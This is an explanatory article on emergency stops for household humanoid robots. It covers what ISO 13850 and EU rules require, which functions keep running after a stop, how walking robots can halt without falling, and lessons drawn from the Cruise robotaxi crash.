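# Emergency stops for household robots: what halts, what keeps working, and how the robot is restarted

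## Household robots and what an emergency stop is

An emergency stop is a control that lets a person halt a dangerous machine with one movement, usually a push on a large red button. Factories have had these buttons for decades, and engineers wrote the rules for them with presses, conveyors and robot arms in mind, which do one job in one place among trained people. A household robot also does physical work, but in a kitchen or a hallway. Newer models also hold conversations, go online and let someone at the manufacturer see through their cameras, so there is more to stop than the motors. Safety standards cover the motors in detail but contain little about these other functions.

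### What household robots can do in late 2026

Most household robots clean floors. A robot vacuum weighs a few kilograms and carries nothing hot, so stopping its motors usually ends the danger. Robots with one or two arms on a wheeled base are much rarer in homes. LG showed one, CLOiD, at the CES trade fair in January 2026. Such a base stays upright without power, but stopping the robot may not end the danger if an arm is holding a hot kettle.

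Humanoids, which have two arms and usually two legs, are becoming more common, but mostly outside the home. According to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year up to then. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth.

The California company 1X has published an unusually full description of NEO compared with other humanoids for the home. The product page, *NEO*, lists a height of 5 feet 6 inches (168 cm), a weight of 66 pounds (30 kg), a carrying capacity of 55 pounds (25 kg), four hours of running time per charge and a hand speed of up to 8 metres per second. NEO takes spoken commands, follows a chore schedule that the owner sets in an app, and has cameras, microphones and a 5G connection. The launch statement, *NEO Home Robot*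 (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), adds that NEO can schedule appointments, remember birthdays and keep grocery lists. For a chore that NEO does not know, the owner can book a "1X Expert", a remote operator who can see through the robot's cameras and control it at a distance. Owners can do the same with a phone and a virtual-reality headset.

It is unclear whether any customer has a NEO yet. At the end of April, 1X reported in *NEO Factory* (2026) that it had taken 10,000 preorders in five days and would ship the first robots in 2026. The robots it was making at the time went first to its own staff, for testing at home. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* and wrote that the chief executive had promised delivery to homes this year. Journalists have also been cautious about what NEO can do alone. In February,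 Merritt (2026) wrote in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that it "still needs help". In July, Vargas (2026) admired the new hands, which can sense touch and control their force, but concluded in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still lacked the reliable autonomy that everyday chores demand.

The "Safety" section of 1X's specifications for NEO lists a soft body, joints without pinch points, low-inertia drives, water protection, and a head injury criterion below 250 (the criterion scores a blow by how sharply it accelerates the head). It doesn't mention an emergency stop. NEO may well have one, since manufacturers often describe such controls only in the owner's manual, but a buyer who puts down the $200 deposit can't learn from the specifications where the button is or what it halts.

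### Soup, shopping and a stop

In an invented example, a household has a robot somewhat more capable than NEO. The robot, which walks on two legs, is carrying a pan of hot soup to the table. It has also filled a basket at an online supermarket but has not yet paid for the €60 order, and it has half written a message to a neighbour about a borrowed ladder. Its microphones monitor the flat for the sound of a fall, because the grandfather lives there and has fallen before. A remote operator, whom the owner booked to help with serving, is watching through the robot's cameras and can take over its arms. Then a small child runs into the robot's path, and the owner presses stop.

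The owner presses the emergency stop because of the child and the soup, but doing so may also interrupt the robot's other tasks. The payment may or may not go through, and the message to the neighbour may be cut off mid-sentence. If the stop shuts down the robot's computer, nothing is monitoring the grandfather. If it shuts down only the motors, a stranger may still be watching the family through the robot. Someone other than the owner chose among these outcomes long before that evening.

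1X's list of functions for NEO includes fetching things, conversation and the remote operator, but not payment or fall detection.

### Stops, pauses and calls for help

*Safety of machinery* (2015), the third edition of standard ISO 13850 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action initiates. Its purpose is to avert or reduce hazards to people, damage to the machinery or damage to "work in progress", such as a piece of metal on a factory lathe. A €60 charge that the owner did not want does not clearly fit any of these categories.

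The robot or its sensors trigger a protective stop automatically, for example when someone comes too close. Depending on the design, the robot may start moving again by itself once the way is clear. In the soup scene, a good robot would have made a protective stop before the owner reached the button.

A pause is an ordinary interruption. If the owner says "wait" while the robot is carrying a pan, the robot stands still, holding the pan, and keeps the task so that it can continue. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called "the Machinery Regulation", describes a similar function, the operational stop, in which the motors keep their energy supply and the control system must monitor and maintain the standstill.

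Power-off is cruder than any of these because it cuts electricity to the whole robot, including its computer. A person needs to power the robot off before reaching into a joint to free a trapped sock, because ISO warns that an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up. Power-off does not cancel what the robot has already set going elsewhere. If the supermarket's server already has the robot's order, the groceries will still arrive.

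Engineers also classify stops by what happens to the motors' power, using a scheme from IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, and the machine coasts, brakes mechanically or drops. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. IEC 60204-1 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, which makes sense because a motor without power cannot start by mistake.

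Not all robot makers follow this pattern. ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button*, a page from a mobile robot's manual, describes a button that halts the drive motors immediately but maintains torque so that the robot does not slide down a slope. As described, the button behaves like a category 2 stop. The choice is even harder for a two-legged robot, which may fall when it loses power.

Unlike a panic button, none of these controls calls for help. The pendant that many older people wear round the neck dials a relative or a monitoring centre, but it leaves any nearby machine running. People could confuse the two because red buttons look alike. Someone who has fallen might crawl to the robot and press its stop, thinking it calls for help. The robot would stop moving, and might also switch off the microphones that would have detected the person. Someone whose hand is caught in the robot's grip might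 squeeze the pendant and reach a call centre while the grip stays closed. Giving the two controls different shapes and plain labels would be a cheap precaution.

### What ISO 13850 requires

Clause 4.1.1 of ISO 13850 sets out the general duties of the machine's designer.

A person must be able to trigger an emergency stop with a single action. A stop button in a phone app doesn't meet this requirement if the owner first has to unlock the phone, open the app and find the right screen.

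The emergency stop must be available and operational at all times, and it must override every other function in every operating mode. This applies whether the robot is walking by itself, copying the movements of an owner in a headset, or following the remote operator's commands.

Once someone presses the button, the stop stays in force until a person deliberately releases it. Engineers call such a stop latched. Until it is released, no start command may take effect "on those operations stopped" by the emergency stop. The person releases, or resets, the stop at the device itself, typically by twisting the button so that it pops out again. The reset must not set the machine moving, which requires a separate restart command.

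Those four words cover a remote operator, so someone in another city who clicks "continue" must not be able to move the arms. But they apply only to what the stop has stopped. ISO uses the term span of control for the section of machinery that a particular stop device governs, and describes that section as "predetermined", so the designer sets its boundary in advance. If the designer left the shopping software outside that boundary, the robot could still pay for groceries while latched and motionless, without breaching the clause.

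Clause 4.1.1.5 requires hazardous movements and operations to stop "in an appropriate manner", without creating additional hazards and without further intervention, so the owner should not have to catch the pan. Designers can choose the rate of deceleration, the stop category and a fixed shutdown sequence. The stop may also trigger a movement, such as a reversal, where that lowers the risk. A robot carrying a pan of soup, for example, might complete a step and lower the pan onto the counter. The robot should end up in a safe state, in which its motion, posture and load pose no hazard.

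The emergency stop also must not impair other protective functions. The standard's examples are industrial: the release of trapped people, fire suppression, and magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece by magnetism and could drop it if the stop cut their current. The robot's grip on the pan is the household equivalent of a magnetic chuck, so the stop should not release it.

The microphones, which detect falls, are harder to classify. ISO defines a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase risk, and the grandfather is at greater risk as soon as fall detection stops. But the standard covers the dangers of machinery, and the robot did not cause his unsteadiness. Both readings are reasonable. A retained function is one that keeps working after the stop because losing it would endanger someone, and ISO 13850 does not settle whether fall detection is one.

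The standard also treats the emergency stop as a complementary measure, so a manufacturer cannot leave out padding, speed limits or proximity sensors just because the owner has a button. EU law likewise describes emergency stop devices as a backup. This matters in a home because the owner is often in another room.

### Can an owner press without thinking?

Under clause 4.1.1.6, the design must ensure that a decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects", so that people can act quickly. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve going into the rollers should not have to wonder whether the stop will ruin a batch.

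In a factory, several facts hold this promise up. Homes lack some of them.

An emergency stop works only if standing still is safe. It almost always is for a conveyor belt, but a robot carrying hot soup can stop safely only if its designers have worked out how to halt it from any point in a stride and with whatever it happens to be carrying. The European Union does not require an emergency stop device on machinery where it would not lessen the risk. Making a stop safe is probably the easiest of the difficulties to solve, because it is a matter of mechanics and engineers can test it before they sell anything.

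The designer must also know which devices the emergency stop affects. A factory press has a wiring diagram, but a home robot gains connections after it is sold. Koetsier describes a video in which a NEO head without a body, a factory reject, starts a film on the television when someone asks it to. Koetsier adds that staff at 1X already use such heads to integrate their entire houses. If the soup robot controlled the lights and the front-door lock in the same way, pressing stop might darken the hall or leave the door locked with a paramedic outside. The designer cannot know what is in the house, and the owner may never have considered what the stop would affect. ISO expects the designer to fix the stop's boundary in advance, but that boundary now changes whenever someone connects a new device, such as a lamp.

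In a factory, the employer pays for the output lost to a needless press and can tell workers to press when in doubt. At home, the person who pressed has to deal with a late dinner and a supermarket delivery slot that has gone to someone else. An owner whose last two stops wrecked an evening may well hesitate before a third, though this is a guess about behaviour, not a measured effect. Clause 4.1.1.6 is meant to prevent that hesitation. Children, however, will press the button because it is red, and they may then twist it back, which is the kind of intentional human action that a reset requires. If such a prank also ends the monitoring of the grandfather, the family may not find out until he falls.

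The promise also depends on people recognising the emergency stop. Unlike workers, a babysitter gets no training. The European Union requires manufacturers to write instructions for non-professional users at a level that suits their likely general education, which helps an owner who reads them but not a guest.

Rainbow Robotics' legged robot, the RBQ, has two emergency controls. According to its manual, the button on the robot's back puts all the joints into a state of high damping, in which the legs resist movement but accept no commands. The other control is an on-screen button marked "Emergency". Rainbow Robotics' *emergency stop procedures* warn that this one cuts power to all the motors and that people should use it only in critical situations. Even someone who has read the instructions therefore has to decide which control suits the emergency. Trained users can perhaps manage that choice,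 but in a household it would require people to weigh the effects of each control, which is what ISO wanted to spare them.

The promise is hardest to keep when the same press could call for opposite responses. For example, the robot may be helping the grandfather out of his chair, with an arm around his back, when he cries out and the owner presses stop. If the arm is crushing him, the robot should let go. If he has lost his footing, letting go will drop him. Pressing stop doesn't indicate which has happened. On an industrial press, the dangerous direction of the ram is known from the start, so the machine can reverse. The household robot's software has to judge the situation when the owner has just shown that they no longer trust its judgement.

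Clause 4.1.1.6 belongs in a home too, because it is a requirement for the designer to meet, not a description of existing conditions. A complicated house makes the requirement harder to meet, but the designer should still handle that difficulty, because a frightened parent has even less time and knowledge to do so.

The demand is also limited to the effects of pressing the button. If the supermarket has already accepted the order, the order is a committed action, meaning that the robot can no longer withdraw it by itself. It stays committed whether or not anyone presses the button, so the owner loses nothing by pressing. But if the stop interrupted a payment so that the money was gone and no groceries were on their way, pressing would have caused the loss, and the manufacturer would have to make sure this couldn't happen.

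A careful manufacturer could therefore keep the promise for most of the soup scene. It is hard to see how anyone could honestly make it today for a robot that lifts people, which is a fair argument for leaving lifting people out of the first home humanoids.

### Which rules apply to a home robot

The main law in the European Union is the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Until then the directive governs machinery, and its rules on emergency stops are much the same.

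Point 1.2.4.3 of Annex III requires machinery to have one or more emergency stop devices, with controls that people can identify, see and reach quickly. The device must stop the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks", and must trigger safeguarding movements where necessary. Releasing the device may permit a restart but must not cause one. The requirement does not apply to machinery whose risk an emergency stop would not lessen, or to portable machines that people hold or guide by hand. For machines designed to work together, point 1.2.4.4 also requires that the stop controls can halt related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. This would seem to cover a robot and a hob sold together as a cooking system.

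Several other provisions in Annex III seem relevant to the soup example. No moving part of a machine, and no piece it holds, may fall. A machine must not start unexpectedly. A failed wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, which matters when a remote operator is steering the robot.

It is uncertain, however, whether these rules cover a home humanoid. Article 2 of the regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use, insofar as they fall under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. NEO has Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G, so the radio directive is clearly relevant. Whether the exclusion applies then depends on whether a walking robot is a "household appliance", a term missing from the regulation's list of definitions. A robot that does the laundry is arguably an appliance like the washing machine. The opposing argument is that legislators had simpler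 devices such as toasters in mind, and that a 30-kilogram machine with free-swinging arms presents exactly the hazards that Annex III addresses. If the exclusion applies, the radio directive and the EU's general product-safety law still cover the robot, but neither requires an emergency stop.

Article 14 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This is broader than the industrial emergency stop in one respect, because it covers the AI system and not only the motors. However, it applies only to high-risk systems, which can include AI in a robot if the AI serves as a safety component, such as collision avoidance, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. Software that buys groceries is unlikely to count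 as high-risk.

These duties were originally due to apply to AI in products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and the postponement followed in 2026. One disputed point in the negotiations was whether machinery makers should have to comply with the AI Act directly or only through the Machinery Regulation. On either schedule, Article 14 does not yet bind any home robot maker.

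Standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows one the EU has formally recognised is presumed to comply with the law. The standard closest to home robots is ISO 13482. Its current edition dates from 2014, and ISO is revising it. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the draft that members voted on that autumn, covers service robots in personal and professional use. It incorporates ISO 13850 by reference, so the duties described above also apply. It takes precedence where it differs from the general rules, because it is a standard for one type of machine. In June 2026 the catalogue entry, ISO's *Robotics*, showed a final draft in the approval phase. The 2014 edition remains current until ISO publishes the new one. The 2024 draft excludes robots manufactured before the publication date, so the new edition may not cover the earliest home humanoids.

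The draft excludes robot toys, robots that are medical devices, and cleaning robots and lawn mowers that have their own standards. It also excludes robots "travelling faster than 20 km/h", presumably to keep out vehicles. Read literally, the standard might not cover 1X's home robot NEO, which has a stated maximum running speed of 6.2 metres per second, or just over 22 km/h. NEO walks at 1.4 metres per second, so 1X could probably solve this by capping its speed in software.

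More importantly, ISO confines the standard's scope "primarily to human safety". The 2024 draft has clauses on stopping the robot and on start and restart interlocks, and a new one on cyber security and data privacy, but its table of contents lists none on purchases or messages. The standard therefore covers the soup but not the €60 order or the note about the ladder.

In the United States, the relevant standard is UL 3300, from the safety organisation UL. It covers robots for service, communication, information, education and entertainment, which is broad enough to include a household humanoid. Compliance is voluntary at the federal level, and no federal rule requires the maker of a home robot to fit an emergency stop, though the Consumer Product Safety Commission can pursue a recall once a dangerous product is on sale. According to Jang and colleagues, 1X will deliver NEO primarily in the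 United States at first and expand to other markets from 2027.

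## Stopping the robot's body without causing a new injury

ISO 13850 requires a stop that creates no additional hazard, but leaves the designer to decide which movement, if any, achieves that. Cutting the power works for most machines, but it can make a household robot drop a pan, roll or fall on someone. The robot can instead hold its position, lower its load or itself, or release whatever it is touching and back away. Any of these responses can injure someone in the wrong situation, and the legs and hands may need different responses.

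### Four responses and their dangers

Cutting the power stops the robot from pushing, and no software fault can make it push again. Whether the robot then holds its position depends on its mechanics. The *Safety* chapter of Standard Bots' manual for a robot arm describes an emergency stop that slows the arm under control, cuts power to its motors and engages brakes, so the arm stays up. Legs may have no such brakes. Rainbow Robotics warns that the legs of its RBQ do not lock when the power goes off, and that the robot can keep sliding or rolling on slopes, stairs or slippery floors.

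A robot that holds its position keeps its motors on to work against gravity. This is suitable when the robot is carrying a full pan, but dangerous when the position itself is causing harm, for example when an arm is pressing someone against a worktop. The robot can hold its position only while its battery, motors and software keep working.

Lowering the robot puts it in a posture that needs no power. Boston Dynamics lets programmers choose how its four-legged robot, Spot, stops. Its *E-Stop Service* lists one stop level that cuts motor power immediately and another in which Spot tries to halt, then sits down before losing power. The company's *Robot Services* warns that an abrupt cut makes the robot drop, and recommends the gentler level where possible. But sitting down takes time and floor space, and in a home a toddler or a cat may be in that space.

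Releasing and backing away is the only response that relieves pressure on a trapped person. It also depends most on the software correctly identifying what the robot is touching. A hand that opens at the wrong moment drops whatever it is holding, and an arm that reverses may hit someone behind it.

### A slope, a hot pan and a trapped hand

A wheeled base stopped on a slope needs its wheels locked. The mobile robot from ROBOTIS locks them with motor torque, which is lost if the battery runs out. A brake that a spring closes when the current stops would hold without power, as the brakes on many robot arms do. However, if the base stops on someone's foot, nobody can push it off while the wheels are locked.

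The NimbRo team at the University of Bonn chose the opposite for its avatar robot, a remotely controlled, two-armed machine of about 140 kilograms on a wheeled base. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) explains that one of the robot's stops removes power from the base so that people can push the robot around. That was sensible on the competition's flat floors. On a ramp that rises one metre in twelve, gravity would pull such a robot downhill with about 114 newtons, the weight of nearly 12 kilograms, and it would roll unless friction in the drive held it. A spring brake with a hand-operated release would probably suit a home better than either design.

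An arm holding a hot pan should stay where it is, and whether it can keep its grip depends on the type of gripper. Robotiq's *How to handle protective stops and emergency stops* explains that the company's self-locking gripper stays closed on an object without current. Robotiq's *Maintaining Grip During Emergency Stop with E‑Pick* warns that an emergency stop can interrupt a vacuum gripper's suction and let the object fall, and advises customers to wire the gripper so that the suction continues during the stop. A robot hand that needs current to keep its fingers closed would have the same problem.

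Even with a firm grip on the pan, a robot that stops suddenly can spill soup forwards, towards whatever it was stopping for. Suppose the robot is walking at 1.4 metres per second, as NEO does. If it slows evenly to a halt over one second, the surface of the soup tilts by about 8 degrees, which raises the soup at the front edge of a pan 24 centimetres wide by 1.7 centimetres. If it halts in 0.3 seconds, the surface tilts by about 25 degrees and the soup rises by nearly 6 centimetres, not counting any sloshing.

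The self-locking mechanism that keeps the gripper from dropping a pan can also keep a person's hand trapped. Robotiq's (2019) gripper manual describes a separate release routine, for use after an emergency stop, that slowly opens the fingers fully. Household robots could follow the same sequence, with the stop ending the squeezing and a separate command opening the gripper. The command could come from a person, who can see whether the fingers are around a saucepan handle or a wrist. Waiting for the command would hurt, and someone alone with the robot would need to be able to give it with their free hand.

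A similar conflict arises when an arm presses a hand against a surface. In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022) took 2,250 measurements of three robot arms striking a force gauge padded to mimic the back of a hand. They covered the arms with a soft skin that could sense contact and trigger a stop. On one arm, the UR10e, a skin that triggered the emergency stop reduced the peak force against a fixed gauge by 56% on average, compared with the bare arm, but the stopped arm could not bounce back and kept clamping the gauge. When the skin triggered a softer protective stop instead, the arm bounced back, but the peak force fell by only 10%.

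The clamping force on the UR10e stayed below 140 newtons, the limit in ISO's guidance for contact with the back of the hand that lasts more than half a second. On a lighter arm, the KUKA iiwa, the force exceeded that limit even with the padding. A hard stop can therefore reduce the force of the impact but leave the hand trapped. The best approach for a household arm might be to stop hard and then ease back a centimetre or two, though Svarny and colleagues did not test that combination.

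A good response is hardest to find when the robot is supporting a person, such as the grandfather getting out of his chair, because the robot may be unable to determine whether to hold on or let go. If the chair is still behind him, the robot could lower him into it. Otherwise it could damp its joints strongly, as the four-legged RBQ does when someone presses its emergency button. A damped arm would yield slowly to a steady push, so a pinned man could free himself. It would also slow a fall, but not prevent it. Applying this to a robot arm is an extrapolation, and a manufacturer would have to test it on weighted dummies long before testing it on people.

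### Why a walking robot cannot just switch off

A two-legged robot in mid-step has one foot in the air and its weight moving forwards, so it falls if it loses power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. An ordinary machine is safe once its energy is gone and stays safe without energy or computation, but a walking robot is safe only while it balances, so its power, sensors and software must all keep working after the stop.

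Ding and colleagues at Siemens studied the problem on a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres beside a conveyor. The G1's task was to pick up a one-inch cube, carry it and put it down. A light curtain guarded the open side. When someone broke its beams or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller outside the robot sent a wireless stop command. A program on the G1's computer received it and signalled the walking software to bring the robot to a balanced stand. No relay cut power to the motors. The stop stayed latched until an operator acknowledged it.

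The team built everything outside the robot from certified industrial components. This showed them that the part nobody can yet certify is everything that happens on the robot after the command arrives. For comparison, they cite a Siemens design for an ordinary machine, in which two heavy-duty switches cut the power. Engineers can calculate that this pair will fail dangerously about 1.5 times in a billion hours, but nobody has such a figure for the G1's balancing software.

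Most of the delay comes from the robot's body, which takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop after the robot receives the signal. The steps before that take at most 120 milliseconds in total: 11 for the light curtain to respond, 4 to 10 for the controller's input, 15 to 40 for its program cycle, usually 30 to 39 for the wireless transmission, and 5 to 20 for reception on the robot. Ding and colleagues put the worst case for the whole chain at about 1.1 seconds, assuming the wireless link works. If the link fails, a timer waits up to 192 milliseconds before it triggers the stop, which by the same addition brings the worst case to nearly 1.3 seconds.

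Faster electronics would therefore hardly help. The G1 can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it generally has to put that foot down in the right place before it can stand still. Too abrupt a halt can push the robot beyond what its balance control can correct and make it fall.

The strongest experimental result concerns lost connections. While the robot was moving, the team interrupted the link in four ways, three times each: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the wired connection behind the access point, and halting the safety controller. In all twelve trials the G1 came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and did not topple. This is encouraging, but twelve trials are too few to show that falls are rare. If one stop in ten ended in a fall, all twelve trials would still succeed more than a quarter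 of the time.

Ding and colleagues do not claim that the complete robot is certified. The G1's onboard computer is ordinary commercial hardware without a safety rating, and nobody has established how the balancing software behaves when something in it fails. The team planned trials in which someone breaks the light curtain or presses the emergency stop while the robot walks, picks up the cube or puts it down. They have not yet reported how reliably those stops succeed, the rate of false stops, the results of repeated resets, the tolerance for lost wireless messages, or the stopping distance at different speeds. They also concede that a stop during handling may leave the object in an uncertain position, though this hardly matters with a one-inch cube.

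Ding and colleagues tentatively liken their stop to category 1, but a category 1 stop ends with the power off, and the G1 stands with its motors on. A humanoid that remains standing under power may therefore fail IEC 60204-1's requirement for emergency stops. One that stands still, sits down and then cuts its own power would be more likely to meet it.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

If some moments are worse than others for stopping, it would help to detect them in advance. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to do this, also on a Unitree G1. They define a value V for every state x of the robot, meaning its posture, position and movement at a given instant:

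V(x) is the probability that a stop beginning in state x brings the robot to its final standing pose within a set time, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint forced past its limit.

A state counts as stoppable if V(x) reaches a chosen threshold. The definition applies to one stopping routine, so a better routine would make more states stoppable.

Measuring V on a real robot would mean stopping it thousands of times and repairing the damage from falls, so Sun and colleagues used a simulator. They recorded the G1 as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it and released it. They then loaded the recorded states into the simulator, triggered the stop from each one and noted whether it succeeded. They trained the network on these results and retrained it repeatedly, each time adding more examples of the kinds of state it had misjudged.

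In simulation, the final network recognised 87.9% of the unsafe states and 94.3% of the safe ones. A network trained on a similar amount of evenly sampled data recognised only 78.3% of the unsafe states. On five new runs of the real G1, the final network recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones, so it raised a false alarm in three safe states out of ten. Sun and colleagues consider these false alarms acceptable for the sake of protecting the robot. In a kitchen, false alarms would repeatedly stop the robot in the middle of chores, and the family might well switch the monitor off.

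The unsafe moments clustered where the robot picked up and put down the object, and were not mainly in the walking. In an evenly sampled set of data from the real robot's runs, about 35% of states were unsafe. The stopping routine always moved the arms to the same final pose, regardless of what was around them, and typically failed when an arm or the upper body hit something while the legs stood still. The same arm movement would also tip a pan of soup. A stop that took account of the task might have prevented most of the failures, but better balance would not have.

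The monitor's prediction is useful but can be wrong, and its network was trained on only one task in one place. When Sun and colleagues raised the floor friction in the simulator, the network's recognition of unsafe states fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot's feet gripped the floor and it tripped in ways the network had not learned. Floor friction varies at least as much in a flat with tiles, carpet and a wet patch by the sink. The 94.1% for the real G1's runs measures how well the network agreed with the simulator, not how often the robot stayed on its feet, because the verdicts came from replaying the robot's states in simulation.

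Sun and colleagues are more optimistic. At the strictest setting they report, their network caught 99.4% of unsafe states in simulation but recognised only 62% of safe ones. They argue that detection above 99% meets the demands of safety integrity level 2, an industrial grade of reliability. A later paper by Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the network, treats such a network as an addition that cannot support certification by itself. This view is more convincing, because a reliability grade has to cover failures of the sensors, the computer and the stopping routine, which a test of the network's predictions does not cover. Even a correct warning is useless if it comes too late for the robot to stop safely. The network would be most useful earlier, when its warning could prompt the robot to slow down or take a shorter step, but Sun and colleagues leave connecting its output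 to the robot's controls to future work.

### Two stops on one robot

Holding position depends on software, so a robot also needs a stop that works when the software has failed. NimbRo's avatar robot has both kinds of stop. A wireless control triggers the software stop, in which the two arms and the separate arm carrying the head hold their positions while the base rolls freely. A button on the robot triggers the hardware stop, which Lenz and colleagues say cuts the battery power and shuts down all the motors, the sensors and the control computer.

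The operator sits strapped into a pair of robot arms, and the equipment at this end has a similar pair of stops. Cutting the power there makes mechanical brakes hold each joint. The avatar uses the same model of arm, so its arms probably hold too, but the paper describes the brakes only for the operator's side. The avatar's fingers and head may behave differently.

This division suits a competition with a trained support crew. In a home, one red button could instead make the robot stop, hold or lower whatever it is carrying, sit down and power off. An independent timer would cut the power if this sequence stalled. Spot's gentler stop level already works roughly like this, though without a load. If the timer runs out while a two-legged robot is still standing, the robot falls, but without the timer, a robot whose software has failed could keep moving. A fall is usually less harmful than letting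 the robot thrash about, but more harmful than leaving it standing quietly with a pan. The timer should therefore respond to movement that continues after the stop, not to a slow sit-down alone.

### Should a stopped robot move somewhere safer?

A robot that freezes in a doorway blocks the way out, and one that freezes beside a cot while holding a hot pan could still burn a child. Moving aside seems the obvious response. Designers of driverless cars reasoned similarly, and many of these cars try to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a fault or a crash, often by pulling over.

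On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian when it moved again after stopping. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired, reconstructed the crash in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California regulator. A human driver in a Nissan hit the pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked, struck her at about 18.6 miles per hour (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped. It stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h).

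Exponent found that the taxi moved the second time because its collision software had wrongly registered an impact on its side, when the woman had been in front of it. The taxi was programmed to pull over after a side impact and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. It was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. It stopped only after its sensors detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

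*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) examines the same evidence independently of Cruise. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, calls "minimal risk" a relative term at best, and argues that a vehicle should not move after a collision until it is clear where everyone at risk is, including anyone who may be underneath. Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman thinks a short wait for them would have been justified, even if it held up traffic. The entry for the recall that followed, *Cruise Llc*, covers 950 units and describes software that could wrongly pull a car over after a crash.

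The argument applies even more strongly to a household robot. Someone who presses the emergency stop has usually seen something that the robot missed or misread. If the robot then tried to move somewhere safer, it would rely on the same sensors and software that had just failed. A child who has fallen against the robot's legs may be below its cameras' view, much as the woman in San Francisco was largely hidden from the taxi's laser sensors.

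Freezing can also hurt people. If the robot has pinned someone against a hot oven door, or is holding a hot pan against a child's arm, the burn gets worse with every second the robot stands still. Svarny and colleagues measured a milder version of this with a robot arm that kept clamping after its emergency stop. Koopman reports that the Cruise taxi came to rest with one of its tyres on the woman's leg. Yet when rescuers arrived, they asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was until they could get her out, because they wanted people to look at the situation before deciding how the car should move next.

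A robot can still make small movements after an emergency stop is triggered. If it is in mid-step, it has to put its foot down to finish stopping. An arm that senses pressure can ease back a few centimetres, with very little force, along the path it has just taken, since that space was free a moment earlier. The arm should stop again if it meets resistance, because the pressure might come from a caught sleeve or a plait of hair, which backing away would pull tighter. The robot should not walk to another part of the room until a person has checked around it and told it to move, even if it is blocking the hall.

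### Choosing the end position before the task begins

A robot's software should not have to work out a safe posture during an emergency. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), writing about factory robots in *Physical AI Safety*, proposes that engineers approve exit states in advance. These are the conditions in which a robot is allowed to end up when it loses permission to continue. The article distinguishes a loss of permission from a fault or a hazard, but the idea also suits emergency stops, because in both cases an action interrupted halfway can create a new danger.

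The manufacturer of a household robot would write an exit for each activity before allowing the robot to do it. The exit for carrying hot liquid would specify what the legs, arms and fingers each do, in what order and within what time. The exit for chopping vegetables would put the blade down on the board. If the engineers could not find an acceptable exit for an activity, such as lifting a person out of the bath, the robot would not offer that activity. This would avoid the failure that Sun and colleagues found, in which one fixed pose was used at every moment of the task.

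Gill-Lakhowal also suggests testing such a system by withdrawing permission at random points and checking the robot's behavior against the approved plan. A manufacturer could have the robot carry a pan of cold water and press stop at random moments in its stride. It would take about 300 successes in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one stop in a hundred fails, and that result would cover only one activity on one kind of floor.

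The table lists exits that seem reasonable for the situations above. They are design proposals that nobody has shown to work in homes.

| Situation | Response | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled base on a slope | Lock the wheels with a brake that needs no power | Nobody can push the base off a foot unless the brake has a manual release |
| Arm holding a hot pan | Slow down smoothly, hold position and keep the grip closed | Soup spills if the stop is abrupt; an arm without brakes drops the pan if power fails |
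| Gripper closed on a hand | Stop squeezing, then open slowly on a separate command | The hand stays trapped until someone gives the command |
| Arm pressing someone against a surface | Stop hard, then ease back a few centimetres with little force | The movement may pull caught hair or clothing |
| Robot supporting a person | Lower the person into a chair if one is there; otherwise yield slowly | The person may still fall, or stay under pressure for some seconds |
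| Two-legged robot in mid-step | Put the foot down, stand balanced, sit when the floor is clear, then cut power | The robot falls if its power, sensors or software fail before it sits |

In the soup scene, the owner presses stop while the robot has one foot in the air. The robot puts the foot down and stands still about a second later, with its fingers closed round the handles and the pan level. Whether the child gets splashed depends mostly on how fast the robot was walking. At 1.4 metres per second, a full pan could well spill over the front. At half that speed, a halt over one second raises the soup by less than a centimetre, so the robot should carry hot liquids under a speed limit and preferably with a lid on. After stopping, it stands with its motors running rather than continuing to the table or reaching across to the counter with a child near its knees. Once an adult has taken the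 pan and moved the child away, the robot can sit down and switch its motors off.

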